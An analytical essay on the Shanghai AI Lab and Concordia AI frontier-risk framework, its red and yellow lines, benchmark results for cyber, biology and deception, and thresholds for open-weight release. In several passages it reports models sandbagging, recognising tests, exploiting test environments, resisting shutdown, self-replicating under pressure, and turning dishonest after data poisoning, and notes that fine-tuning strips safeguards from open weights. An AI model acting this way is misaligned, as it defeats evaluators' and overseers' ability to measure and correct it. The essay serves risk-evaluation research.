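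The inference can fail in either direction. Tests can raise a false alarm, because a model that is excellent at spotting mistakes in a written laboratory procedure may still be of little help to a would-be poisoner, who also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Tests can also miss a danger. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to elicit it, or that the model deliberately underperformed.

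A correct evaluation result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because a change in the deployment environment can considerably alter the model's risk, as Tse and colleagues point out. For example, a model that was harmless to a water company may become dangerous once the company connects its pumps to the internet.

An event tree makes the assumptions explicit and shows how much the result depends on them. Suppose four steps lead from a request to a city without water, and experts put the chance of each step, given the ones before it, at between 10% and 50%. Multiplying the four chances gives one in ten thousand (0.1⁴) at the low end and one in sixteen (0.5⁴) at the high end. Modest disagreement about each step produces estimates that differ by a factor of 625, so the same model could end up in the green zone or the red zone.

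More testing narrows the range only if each test adds new information. The framework also recommends methods for revising a probability as evidence arrives, such as when testers try and fail to get dangerous help from a model. If an assessor starts with a 20% belief that the model has the ability, and testers would miss it 60% of the time if it were there, one failed attempt lowers the belief to about 13% (0.2 × 0.6, divided by 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8). Five failed attempts lower it to about 2%. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the model is hiding the ability, all five fail for the same reason, and the later attempts add almost no evidence.

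The yellow line addresses this uncertainty by requiring a developer to act once a plausible threat scenario begins to take shape, even if the developer can't show that a disaster is likely. This is sensible because missing a true warning may contribute to irreversible harm, while reacting to a false one loses the developer some weeks and annoys some customers.

A yellow line works only if it is far enough from the red line, and nobody knows how to measure that distance. *Towards AI-45° Law* calls for scientific consensus on the nature of the risks and where the boundaries belong, but that consensus does not yet exist for most of the areas in the framework. A yellow line also works only if abilities grow gradually enough for testers to catch a model between the two lines. If one generation of models falls well short of the yellow line and the next can already do everything a criminal group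 needs, the developer gets no warning.

What it means to cross a red line is also ambiguous. In its 2025 test report, Shanghai AI Lab concluded that none of the models it tested had crossed one. The lab must mean that its results did not make a catastrophic outcome likely enough to count as intolerable. Red lines are defined as outcomes, so the finding would literally mean only that no catastrophe took place during the tests. A red-zone decision is therefore a forecast, and making it requires some idea of what probability is too high.

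*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* sets out a stricter method for that step. A developer first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses one measurable indicator of danger and one of how well its safeguards work. Finally, it uses a risk model to show that meeting the safeguard target keeps the remaining risk within the limit. For the water pumps, the limit might be a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year that an attack leaves a city without water for a week. The indicator of danger might be whether a model can write working attack code for a quarter of the practice systems. Any model that can would then need filters that stop, say, 99.9% of requests for such code.

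The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework is looser. Its severity and likelihood scales let a developer rank one scenario above another, but the red and yellow lines, as Tse and colleagues present them, are verbal descriptions without a probability or a number of deaths. For their own open-weight thresholds, Tse and colleagues recommend "a holistic judgment" over a separate test for each dimension of the analysis.

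There are reasonable arguments for leaving out numerical limits. When honest estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, a precise limit implies knowledge that nobody has, and a developer under pressure can adjust its assumptions until its estimate falls just below the limit. The drawback of relying on judgement is that two developers can look at the same results, choose different zones, and both claim to have followed the framework, and an outsider would struggle to prove either of them wrong.

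Numerical thresholds would be better added to the yellow lines first, because testers can directly observe how many practice systems a model breaks into or how often it copies itself without permission. The thresholds would still be partly arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether a model had reached them.

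## How models were tested against the lines

The framework describes its red and yellow lines in words, so testers have to decide which score on which test counts as crossing one. Shanghai AI Lab first did this in July 2025, the month version 1.0 of the framework came out. The lab ran eleven experiments on 18 models and concluded that none had crossed a red line. Its February 2026 update covers newer models in five of the seven test areas. Concordia AI runs separate tests and publishes a risk index for models from 15 developers.

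### The July 2025 results

Thirteen of the 18 models had downloadable weights, and the other five were available only through their developers' services. To see how risk changes with a model's size and generation, the laboratory tested recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 alongside models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which were far from the frontier. The only OpenAI models tested were GPT-4o and o4-mini, which the laboratory described as the latest in OpenAI's small series. Its statement that "all recent frontier AI models" were in the green and yellow zones is therefore broader than the sample supports.

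| Area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving tasks from security contests; attacking practice systems without human help | All models green |
| Biological and chemical harm | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures; knowing about dangerous agents, and refusing to share that knowledge | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in dialogue | Most models yellow |
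| Strategic deception and scheming | Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents defrauding people together | No zone |

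Only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, reached the yellow zone for deception and self-replication. The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually declining among newer models.

### Laboratory mistakes in biology

In one biology test, BioLP-Bench, the testers gave models 800 laboratory procedures with errors deliberately added. A model had to find the mistake that would ruin the experiment and ignore harmless changes. People with a relevant degree and practical laboratory experience had found 38.4% of the mistakes. OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 found 44.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 found 20.9%.

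DeepSeek-R1 did much better on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about fixing failed experiments. It scored 76.9%, the best result of any model and close to the human experts' 79.0%. A model that can pick the right correction from a list may still struggle to find an error unaided, so how dangerous it appears depends partly on the question format. On difficult DNA cloning tasks, the best models scored 45.5%, well below the experts' 60%.

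Shanghai AI Lab did not conclude from these scores that the models had crossed the yellow line. It treats automated tests as a substitute for a more direct experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It also wanted a more detailed study of who might misuse the models and how. This caution is reasonable, but "unable to rule out" yellow gives a developer little guidance. It would be safer for a developer to apply yellow-zone safeguards until better tests show that it can relax them.

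### From a score to a zone in cyber offence

The laboratory's cyber tests show how it uses scores to place models in zones. They cover the risk that a model could make a human attacker more effective and the risk that it could carry out an attack by itself.

For the first danger, the laboratory used CyBench, a set of 40 tasks from professional security contests. In each task, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The laboratory assumed an attacker who has some technical knowledge and uses the model to exploit known weaknesses faster. The model worked on a practice computer with security tools and internet access, and received only essential information about the task. It had one run at each task, with at most 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer.

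The laboratory then calculated a safety score:

safety score = 1 − share of tasks solved

DeepSeek-R1 solved ten of the 40 tasks, more than any other model. Its success rate was 25%, so its safety score was 0.75. The laboratory set the yellow line at 0.6, and a model triggers the warning only if it scores below that. DeepSeek-R1 therefore stayed in the green zone on this test. It would have had to solve at least 17 tasks to cross the line.

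The laboratory built PACEbench, which had 15 scenarios at the time, to test whether models could carry out attacks without human help. Nine scenarios, which made up 30% of the total score, involved a single known flaw. Three, making up 20%, required the model to work out which of several computers were vulnerable. One, also 20%, required a chain of successful attacks across two connected networks, and the last two, 30% together, placed a firewall in the way. A model had up to five attempts at each scenario and needed only one success. The yellow line for this test was a safety score of 0.5.

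The table converts results for a selection of models into safety scores. The PACEbench column uses the same subtraction as the CyBench one.

| Model | CyBench tasks solved, of 40 | CyBench safety score (yellow below 0.6) | PACEbench result | PACEbench safety score (yellow below 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 10 | 0.75 | 13.3% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 0.78 | 41.7% | 0.58 |
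| o4-mini | 9 | 0.78 | 38.3% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 0.80 | 26.7% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 4 | 0.90 | 6.7% | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0% | 1.00 |

Every model scored above both cut-offs, so the laboratory put them all in the green zone for cyber offence. Some were much closer to yellow than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got into the first computer in the chain scenario but, like every other model, failed to complete the chain. If it had succeeded, its result would have risen by 20 percentage points to 61.7%, and its safety score would have fallen to 0.38, well into the yellow zone.

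PACEbench's all-or-nothing scoring makes it less useful as an early warning. A model that completes most of the chain scores zero, the same as one that cannot start. The next model might then cross the yellow line with a single success, without the warning that partial results would have given.

The laboratory states in its abstract that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. In its detailed conclusions, however, it writes that it cannot rule out that frontier models have crossed the yellow lines, and it recommends stronger safeguards for models near or past them. A green result therefore means that a model did not trigger the laboratory's warning, but it does not establish that the model is safely below the line.

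The red line for cyber offence has no cut-off score. The laboratory describes it as the capacity to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks, and considers current benchmarks too limited and unrealistic to test for that. It recommends simulations that closely resemble critical infrastructure, with security experts making the final judgement. The finding that no model crossed this red line is therefore inferred from failure at easier tasks. The inference is good for these 18 models, since a model that cannot get through two small practice networks is unlikely to disable a power grid, but it becomes less convincing as models start to pass the easier tests.

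The term "safety score" is also misleading here, because the score measures how often a model fails at hacking tasks and doesn't account for whether the developer's filters would stop a criminal from using it. Any model that gets better at these tasks must score lower, even if its developer has made it harder to misuse. Shanghai AI Lab found that more capable models had lower CyBench safety scores and described this as an inherent trade-off, but the pattern follows from how the score is calculated.

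### What the February 2026 update added

Version 1.5 covers 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Z.AI. The other five come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The list includes none of the 18 models from 2025 and no newer DeepSeek model.

To test cyber offence, Liu and colleagues added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, bringing the total to 32. They also tried a defensive exercise in which a "red team" of AI agents attacks a system and a "blue team" repairs it, over repeated rounds. The exercise raised the rate at which models repaired security flaws. That could help defenders, but it does not make a model that a criminal has already downloaded less capable of attacks.

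In the persuasion tests, ten new models tried to change the opinions of other models. Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. A training method reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62.36% without reducing general ability. This best-case reduction is the largest measured improvement among the main results. Liu and colleagues describe the method as a remedy for "persuasion vulnerabilities", which suggests it makes models harder to persuade. If so, it would protect AI agents from manipulation by other agents but leave people as exposed as before.

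On deception, the researchers found that contaminating just 1% to 5% of a model's training data with bad examples was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated subjects. Reducing the share of bad examples improved honesty scores only slightly. A developer that adapts a model with data from its own users would therefore have to check that data very carefully, and even then could not count on the model being honest.

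The area of uncontrolled AI research changed the most. In 2025, the laboratory tested for hidden goals. The update adds tests of what it calls "misevolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it collects memories and creates tools for itself. For example, an agent might remember a shortcut that earned a good score and keep using it where it causes harm. Reminding agents to act safely gave only superficial protection. The researchers also observed agents running on OpenClaw, a program for autonomous AI agents, as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. They found that this contact may not make the agents less safe, but they observed only one community.

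To test for self-replication, the researchers added a scenario in which an agent has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination. They looked for agents that spread to more machines or acted to keep themselves running. This is a harder test than checking whether an agent can copy itself without these pressures, because it also examines what might lead the agent to do so.

Shanghai AI Lab calls version 1.5 "an incremental update", and it is best read alongside the 2025 report. The new tests are more current for the five areas they cover, but the older models keep their earlier zones because the researchers did not retest them. For biological and chemical harm and for collusion, the July 2025 results are still the laboratory's latest in this series. The lack of newer results is awkward because the laboratory could not rule out yellow for biology even in the older models.

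The two reports are also hard to compare by zone. The overview table in the 2025 report has a zone column, but the corresponding table in version 1.5 does not. The abstract of version 1.5 leaves out whether any model crossed a line and focuses more on new dangers and possible remedies.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI tracks models over time on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it introduced in 2025 with a post titled *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, but not persuasion.

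Each model receives a Capability Score and a Safety Score. Benchmarks of hacking and laboratory skills measure dangerous ability. Other tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists attempts to talk it out of refusing, and how honest it is. Concordia AI also gives each model a Risk Index for each of the four areas, but the launch post doesn't include the formula. Concordia AI pays particular attention to models for which no other model has both higher capability and lower safety. Most of these are reasoning models.

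Counting safeguards separately can reverse a model's risk rating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst PACEbench safety score in Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests because it was the best at attacking systems. On Concordia AI's platform, the Claude and GPT families had consistently low Risk Indices in all four areas. Both results can be correct because PACEbench measures only the ability to attack.

Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Among Chinese developers' models, the indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. On one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of all the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

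Concordia AI's May 2026 update reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, and the August headline read "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". Concordia AI did not name the threshold in that headline, so it may not be a red or yellow line from the framework. Version 2.0 may also have changed how the index works, so the severalfold rise does not necessarily mean that models became several times as dangerous.

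In its November 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and with Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas tested. The model could help people find and exploit security flaws, but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In some tests it also acted to avoid being shut down.

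The same evaluation shows that a model with low ability can still be unsafe to release. When testers adapted their attacks to the defences of DeepSeek's model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

### How much a green result supports

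A green result is usually based on a model's failure to do something dangerous. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* calls this an inability argument: a model that cannot perform the necessary steps cannot cause the harm. This is the simplest kind of safety argument, but it fails if the testers have not brought out everything the model can do.

Shanghai AI Lab's own figures show how easily this can happen. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B solved two of the 40 CyBench tasks with its reasoning mode off and seven with it on, using the same weights. Many other failures came when models reached the 30-message limit, which a criminal would not have to follow. Better instructions, better tools or additional training might raise the scores further, and anyone with the weights can do that training. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 through an API, and such tests cannot show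 what the model could do after more training.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Concordia AI saw this frequently with DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, including in tests of shutdown resistance, and advised caution in interpreting those results. This recognition could bias results in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects to be watched, making the result too reassuring, or it might treat an artificial emergency as fiction and act more dramatically than it would in real use.

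Success is usually stronger evidence than failure, because a model cannot solve a task that is beyond it unless it gets the answer another way. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model had some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. In Shanghai AI Lab's CyBench runs, models had unrestricted internet access, and people often publish solutions to old contest tasks. Some scores could therefore overstate a model's skill, which would make the yellow line too sensitive.

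With only 40 tasks, chance also affects the result. If the tasks are a random sample of those an attacker might face, DeepSeek-R1's ten successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 14% and 40% (95% confidence interval). The yellow line begins just above 40%. Green is therefore the more likely zone, but by a smaller margin than the gap between 0.75 and 0.6 suggests.

The cut-offs are a weaker point. Shanghai AI Lab based them on test results it had already seen, and it offered no calculation connecting a safety score of 0.6 or 0.5 to the chance of a serious attack. A cut-off of 0.6 for both benchmarks would have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the yellow zone, and a CyBench cut-off of 0.8 would have put four models there, including DeepSeek-R1. The laboratory calls its thresholds a preliminary reference, and developers should treat them as one.

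Others can still apply the published cut-offs to later models. The top CyBench score in Concordia AI's platform rose from 25.0 to 40.0 in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line is also 40.0, and one more solved task would cross it. The two organisations may have tested models differently, so this does not establish that a model had reached yellow, but it does show that the gap between the best model and the line could close within about a year. The UK government's AI Security Institute saw similar progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models first succeeded in 2025 at expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

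A green result is most convincing when a model fails by a wide margin. Llama 3.1 8B solved no CyBench tasks and scored zero on PACEbench, and better prompting would probably not make it a capable attacker. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much less certain, since success in one scenario would have changed its zone. Publishing the distance to the cut-off, and how it changes with more attempts or better tools, would give a developer more information than the colour alone.

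## Why open weights call for lower thresholds

In its 2025 tests, Shanghai AI Lab applied the same thresholds to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to models hosted only on their developers' servers. In their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues hold that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured ability than a hosted one. By that reasoning, the tests were too lenient on open-weight models.

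### The argument for a lower threshold

The first argument for lower thresholds is that a developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them. A developer that discovers a danger in a hosted model can withdraw it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

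Safeguards that run on a developer's servers do not cover copies of the model that others run themselves. The developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off.

A model's weights retain the refusals it learned in training, but further training can remove them. This premise has the most evidence. Casper and colleagues report that people have adapted thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that someone with enough data and computing power can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make this harder.

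The last premise is that publication gives more kinds of people access, including some whom a hosted service would have turned away or banned.

Casper gave feedback on the framework, and Tse and colleagues repeatedly cite his paper, so the two works are not fully independent. But one of his co-authors is a researcher at Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, which has a strong interest in continued open releases.

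Suppose that the safeguards on a hosted service stop 95 of every 100 attempts to use a model for a cyberattack. With published weights, all 100 attempts go ahead. To keep the expected number of successful attacks the same, each attempt must be 20 times less likely to succeed, or 40 times if publication also doubles the number of attempts. The model therefore has to be much less capable, which means a lower threshold for open weights.

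The factor falls to two if the hosted safeguards stop only half of the attempts and publication attracts no new ones. The case for a lower threshold therefore depends on how well the hosted safeguards work, and a poorly protected hosted model should have almost as low a threshold as an open one. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast is less clear in practice, because some companies let customers train hosted models further, which can also override refusals.

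Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be, and they leave some doubt about which measurement of a model's ability a developer should compare with it. For a hosted model, they accept a test of the system as customers will use it, with its safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, they want testers to modify the model as an attacker would and measure the most dangerous version they can produce. They cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without safeguards widens as models grow.

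A developer that tests the modified version has already counted what an attacker gains by removing the refusals, so it should not lower the threshold again for that reason. The other reasons for a lower threshold still apply: nobody can monitor the downloaded copies, more people can attempt an attack, and better tools may get more out of the same weights two years later. Tse and colleagues recommend both the tougher test and the lower threshold without explaining how to combine them.

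### Four kinds of actor

To judge who could exploit a published model, Tse and colleagues describe four types of actor:

- Ordinary users run a model as they find it and rely on tools that others have published.
- Skilled developers can adapt a model with public software on a single powerful machine.
- Professional teams can retrain a model more thoroughly and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

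A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download a version they could not have made themselves. It would therefore be a mistake to set the threshold by what a typical user can do alone.

Elsewhere in the framework, however, Tse and colleagues write that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The two statements are compatible if most people cannot afford to run the largest models even after someone else has adapted them. That protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper, since the weights will still be available.

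The four types mainly rank people by their skill with AI models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, separates six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Separating them matters most for biological weapons. Tse and colleagues' scheme would class a trained virologist who has never modified a model as an ordinary user, below a programmer who knows no biology. Yet the virologist could do far more than the programmer with a model whose refusals someone else had removed.

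The simpler scheme is adequate for estimating who can remove safeguards, but a developer needs something closer to Zhang's list to estimate who could then cause a catastrophe.

### What society can absorb

Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension to the three in E-T-C analysis (deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability). The fourth is societal resilience (R), a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from AI. Their examples include teaching people to recognise false information, improving cybersecurity, and requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to check customers' orders.

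Their rule is that a model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together outpace what R can absorb. It can be written as an inequality:

exposure from E, T and C > harm that R can absorb

The inequality only summarises a judgement, since Tse and colleagues give no units for either side. But it does imply that the same model can be acceptable in one place or year and unacceptable in another. For example, a model that helps people design dangerous genetic sequences is less of a threat where every DNA supplier screens its orders and hospitals stock treatments than where neither precaution exists.

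Version 1.0 of the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework did not include resilience as a dimension. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 test report lists only environment, source and capability for that version. It is unclear whether resilience was added as the fourth dimension in version 2.0 in July 2026 or in the open-weight framework in November. Tse and colleagues attribute the red and yellow lines to version 2.0, but they do not attribute resilience to it or present resilience as their own addition.

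Including resilience makes sense, because the harm from an attack depends on the victims' defences as well as the attacker's tools. But resilience is hard to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few attempts. It proposes indicators of a country's underlying vulnerability, its capacity to cope just after a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. For cyberattacks, the indicators include how quickly organisations install security updates. For biological and chemical attacks, they include stocks of medical countermeasures.

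Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia with public data. It was useful for finding some gaps, such as weak stockpiling for health emergencies, but they did not attempt an overall score. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no defined ideal or comparable results for other countries. They found no cybersecurity index with enough detail to use, and they left out loss of control because the concepts needed to assess it were underdeveloped.

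Researchers can measure parts of resilience, but nobody can yet give an overall figure to compare with a model's abilities. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, stress that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. A country with excellent hospitals may have badly protected power stations. A developer would do better to name the specific defences it relies on for each red line and check that they exist.

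Even if national resilience could be scored perfectly, a developer would still have to choose which society's score to use. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society at the time of release", but people in almost every country can download published weights, and an attacker in one country can strike another. The cautious choice is to use the least prepared society that an attacker could plausibly target. Measuring resilience at the time of release is also a problem because defences can deteriorate later, for instance when a government stops paying for its stockpiles, and the developer cannot then take the model back.

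Simons and colleagues also warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword that shifts responsibility to the people downstream, who must adjust to whatever companies release. The inequality carries that danger because a developer can satisfy it either by making a safer model or by assuming that everyone else will cope.

### What each risk zone allows

The framework connects the result of this assessment to a decision about release.

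| Zone | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full release of the weights | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for versions that others may modify, including malicious ones; the developer publishes documentation and follows reports of the model's effects |
| Yellow | Restricted or staged release | The developer and hosting platforms apply safeguards; access may go to vetted researchers, to approved users for specific purposes, or to customers of a hosted service while the developer considers publishing the weights |
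| Red | Suspension of release | The developer postpones release and evaluates the model again |

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) had already proposed tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues link these tiers to the zones of an existing framework. They also set a strict condition for the green zone, requiring a developer to be satisfied with modified versions of its model as well as the one it publishes.

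That condition is hard to meet with tests alone. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that available tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. Tse and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that estimates of residual risk are less certain for open-weight models, because nobody knows how well the safety training will survive. They want developers to report that uncertainty.

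The yellow zone is the least clear. Staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, gives defenders time to prepare and testers time to find faults. But if the last stage is publishing the weights, the developer loses the controls that made the risk tolerable. For the scheme to be consistent, the model should have moved into the green zone by then, either because the developer has made it safer or because society's defences have improved. Tse and colleagues do not say what evidence would justify publishing the weights.

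If a developer discovers after publishing a model's weights that the model belongs in the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend it. The framework then relies on the wider ecosystem to respond. Hosting platforms, for example, can restrict access to the files they host, but not to copies that people already have.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

Since so few safeguards survive publication, Tse and colleagues rely heavily on what a developer does before training, mainly data filtering. A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when it processes an enormous collection of text. The developer first removes documents on subjects such as making disease agents more dangerous, so the model never learns that material. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes much more work than removing its refusals to discuss it.

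*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites work by O'Brien and colleagues on a 6.9-billion-parameter language model. Filtering its training data made the model ten times more robust to malicious further training than the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

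The method works on specialised biological models too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data. The models, especially the larger ones, became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but did as well as before on other proteins. Developers would want this result because most medical research on proteins has nothing to do with viruses.

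Filtering may also work better in combination with other methods. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical texts out of the training data and also trained the model at intervals to become worse at predicting such texts. In a model with one billion parameters, restoring the missing knowledge through further training then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The result is promising but far from proof that the method would protect a frontier model, because medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and a billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

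Tse and colleagues recommend several layers of defence because filtering training data has limits. A model that never learned a dangerous subject can still use information it gets later, such as documents it retrieves with a search tool. Researchers also do not yet know which training material produces which abilities, or how to find all the relevant material in a very large collection.

The evidence is also more mixed than their summary suggests. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that filtering a whole scientific field seems to work better than filtering a narrow topic. They leave open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities, such as hacking, that are closely tied to useful ones. Finding a security flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, so removing that knowledge would make the model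 worse at programming, one of the main things customers pay for.

The framework's strongest safeguard is therefore much better suited to biology than to cyber offence. If a developer has filtered a biology model's training data and tested the model's resistance, it could reasonably use a somewhat higher threshold for that model. It has no comparable reason to raise the threshold for hacking.

The other methods are weaker or less mature. Some researchers try to make refusals harder to remove, or to make a trained model "unlearn" a subject. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of erasing it. A newer approach puts selected abilities in separate parts of a model, so the developer can leave those parts out of the published version. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

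The developer also has to choose what to filter before it knows what the finished model can do. If the filter misses something important, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

### Whether openness helps defenders enough

Tse and colleagues also make a substantial case for publishing weights. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study a model's internal workings. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Open weights also spread control over AI beyond a few companies and countries.

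Most of these benefits are reasons to accept some risk, but they do not reduce it. Better translation into a neglected language, for example, does not stop a cyberattack. Benefits that help defenders could raise the threshold again, because they increase the harm that society can absorb. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers might raise capability thresholds over time if the open community proves good at finding and fixing threats.

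Open weights have helped a defender in at least one real case. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Z.AI's open model to fight off an intruder after a commercial frontier model had refused to help. A hosted model's filter that blocks questions about attacks can also block the victim of one, while a defender with its own copy of a model can use it without a provider's permission.

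The two sides disagree about how far the example generalises. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the risk-rating organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

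Papadatos has the better argument where the most dangerous abilities are concerned. As Zhang points out, an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every one. Defenders must also test a repair before they install it on equipment that people depend on. Zhang cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. Hugging Face's difficulty came from a refusal, which a hosted provider could address by giving verified security teams a less restricted service.

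The balance also differs between types of harm. In cybersecurity, the same model can find a flaw and help write the repair, sometimes within hours. In biology, a model might help design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Openness could eventually justify a higher threshold for some cyber abilities if developers can show that defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, but the case for a higher threshold is much weaker for biological weapons.

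A developer can gain part of a model's defensive benefit by giving security teams early access, so that they can fix the flaws the model finds before attackers get the weights.

### A judgement by an interested party

Like the red and yellow lines, the open-weight threshold has no numerical value. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing AI risk thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts a qualitative limit on risk if the company states it clearly and explicitly. A qualitative limit can constrain a company if it is specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach.

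The limit in the open-weight framework is less specific. A developer must weigh four dimensions together and can offset worrying results on three with an optimistic view of the fourth. Resilience is the easiest to be optimistic about because it is the hardest to measure and describes other people's preparations.

Developers also have reasons to favour release. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes Chinese companies' various attempts to earn revenue from the popularity of their open models, with uncertain prospects. Holding back a model hurts a company whose business depends on wide adoption. The state has also encouraged openness, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 to be an unacceptable risk.

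Z.AI has an incentive to publish its models' weights, and its founder, Tang Jie, also makes a seemingly sincere argument for doing so. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that he wrote in an internal memo that security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Someone who believes this will tend to rate society's resilience highly and expect openness to raise it further, so even an honest assessment could favour the decision that is profitable for the company.

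Thresholds set in advance and independent review would make the framework harder for developers to interpret in their own favour. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, a model reaches the yellow zone when it solves more than 40% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer could, for example, announce in advance that it will use 20% for any model whose weights it plans to publish. DeepSeek-R1 solved 25% of the tasks, so it would have been yellow instead of green. Like the original 40%, the figure would be arbitrary but checkable. An independent body could also judge resilience, because a developer has an interest in rating its own defences highly when that rating determines whether it may release its product.

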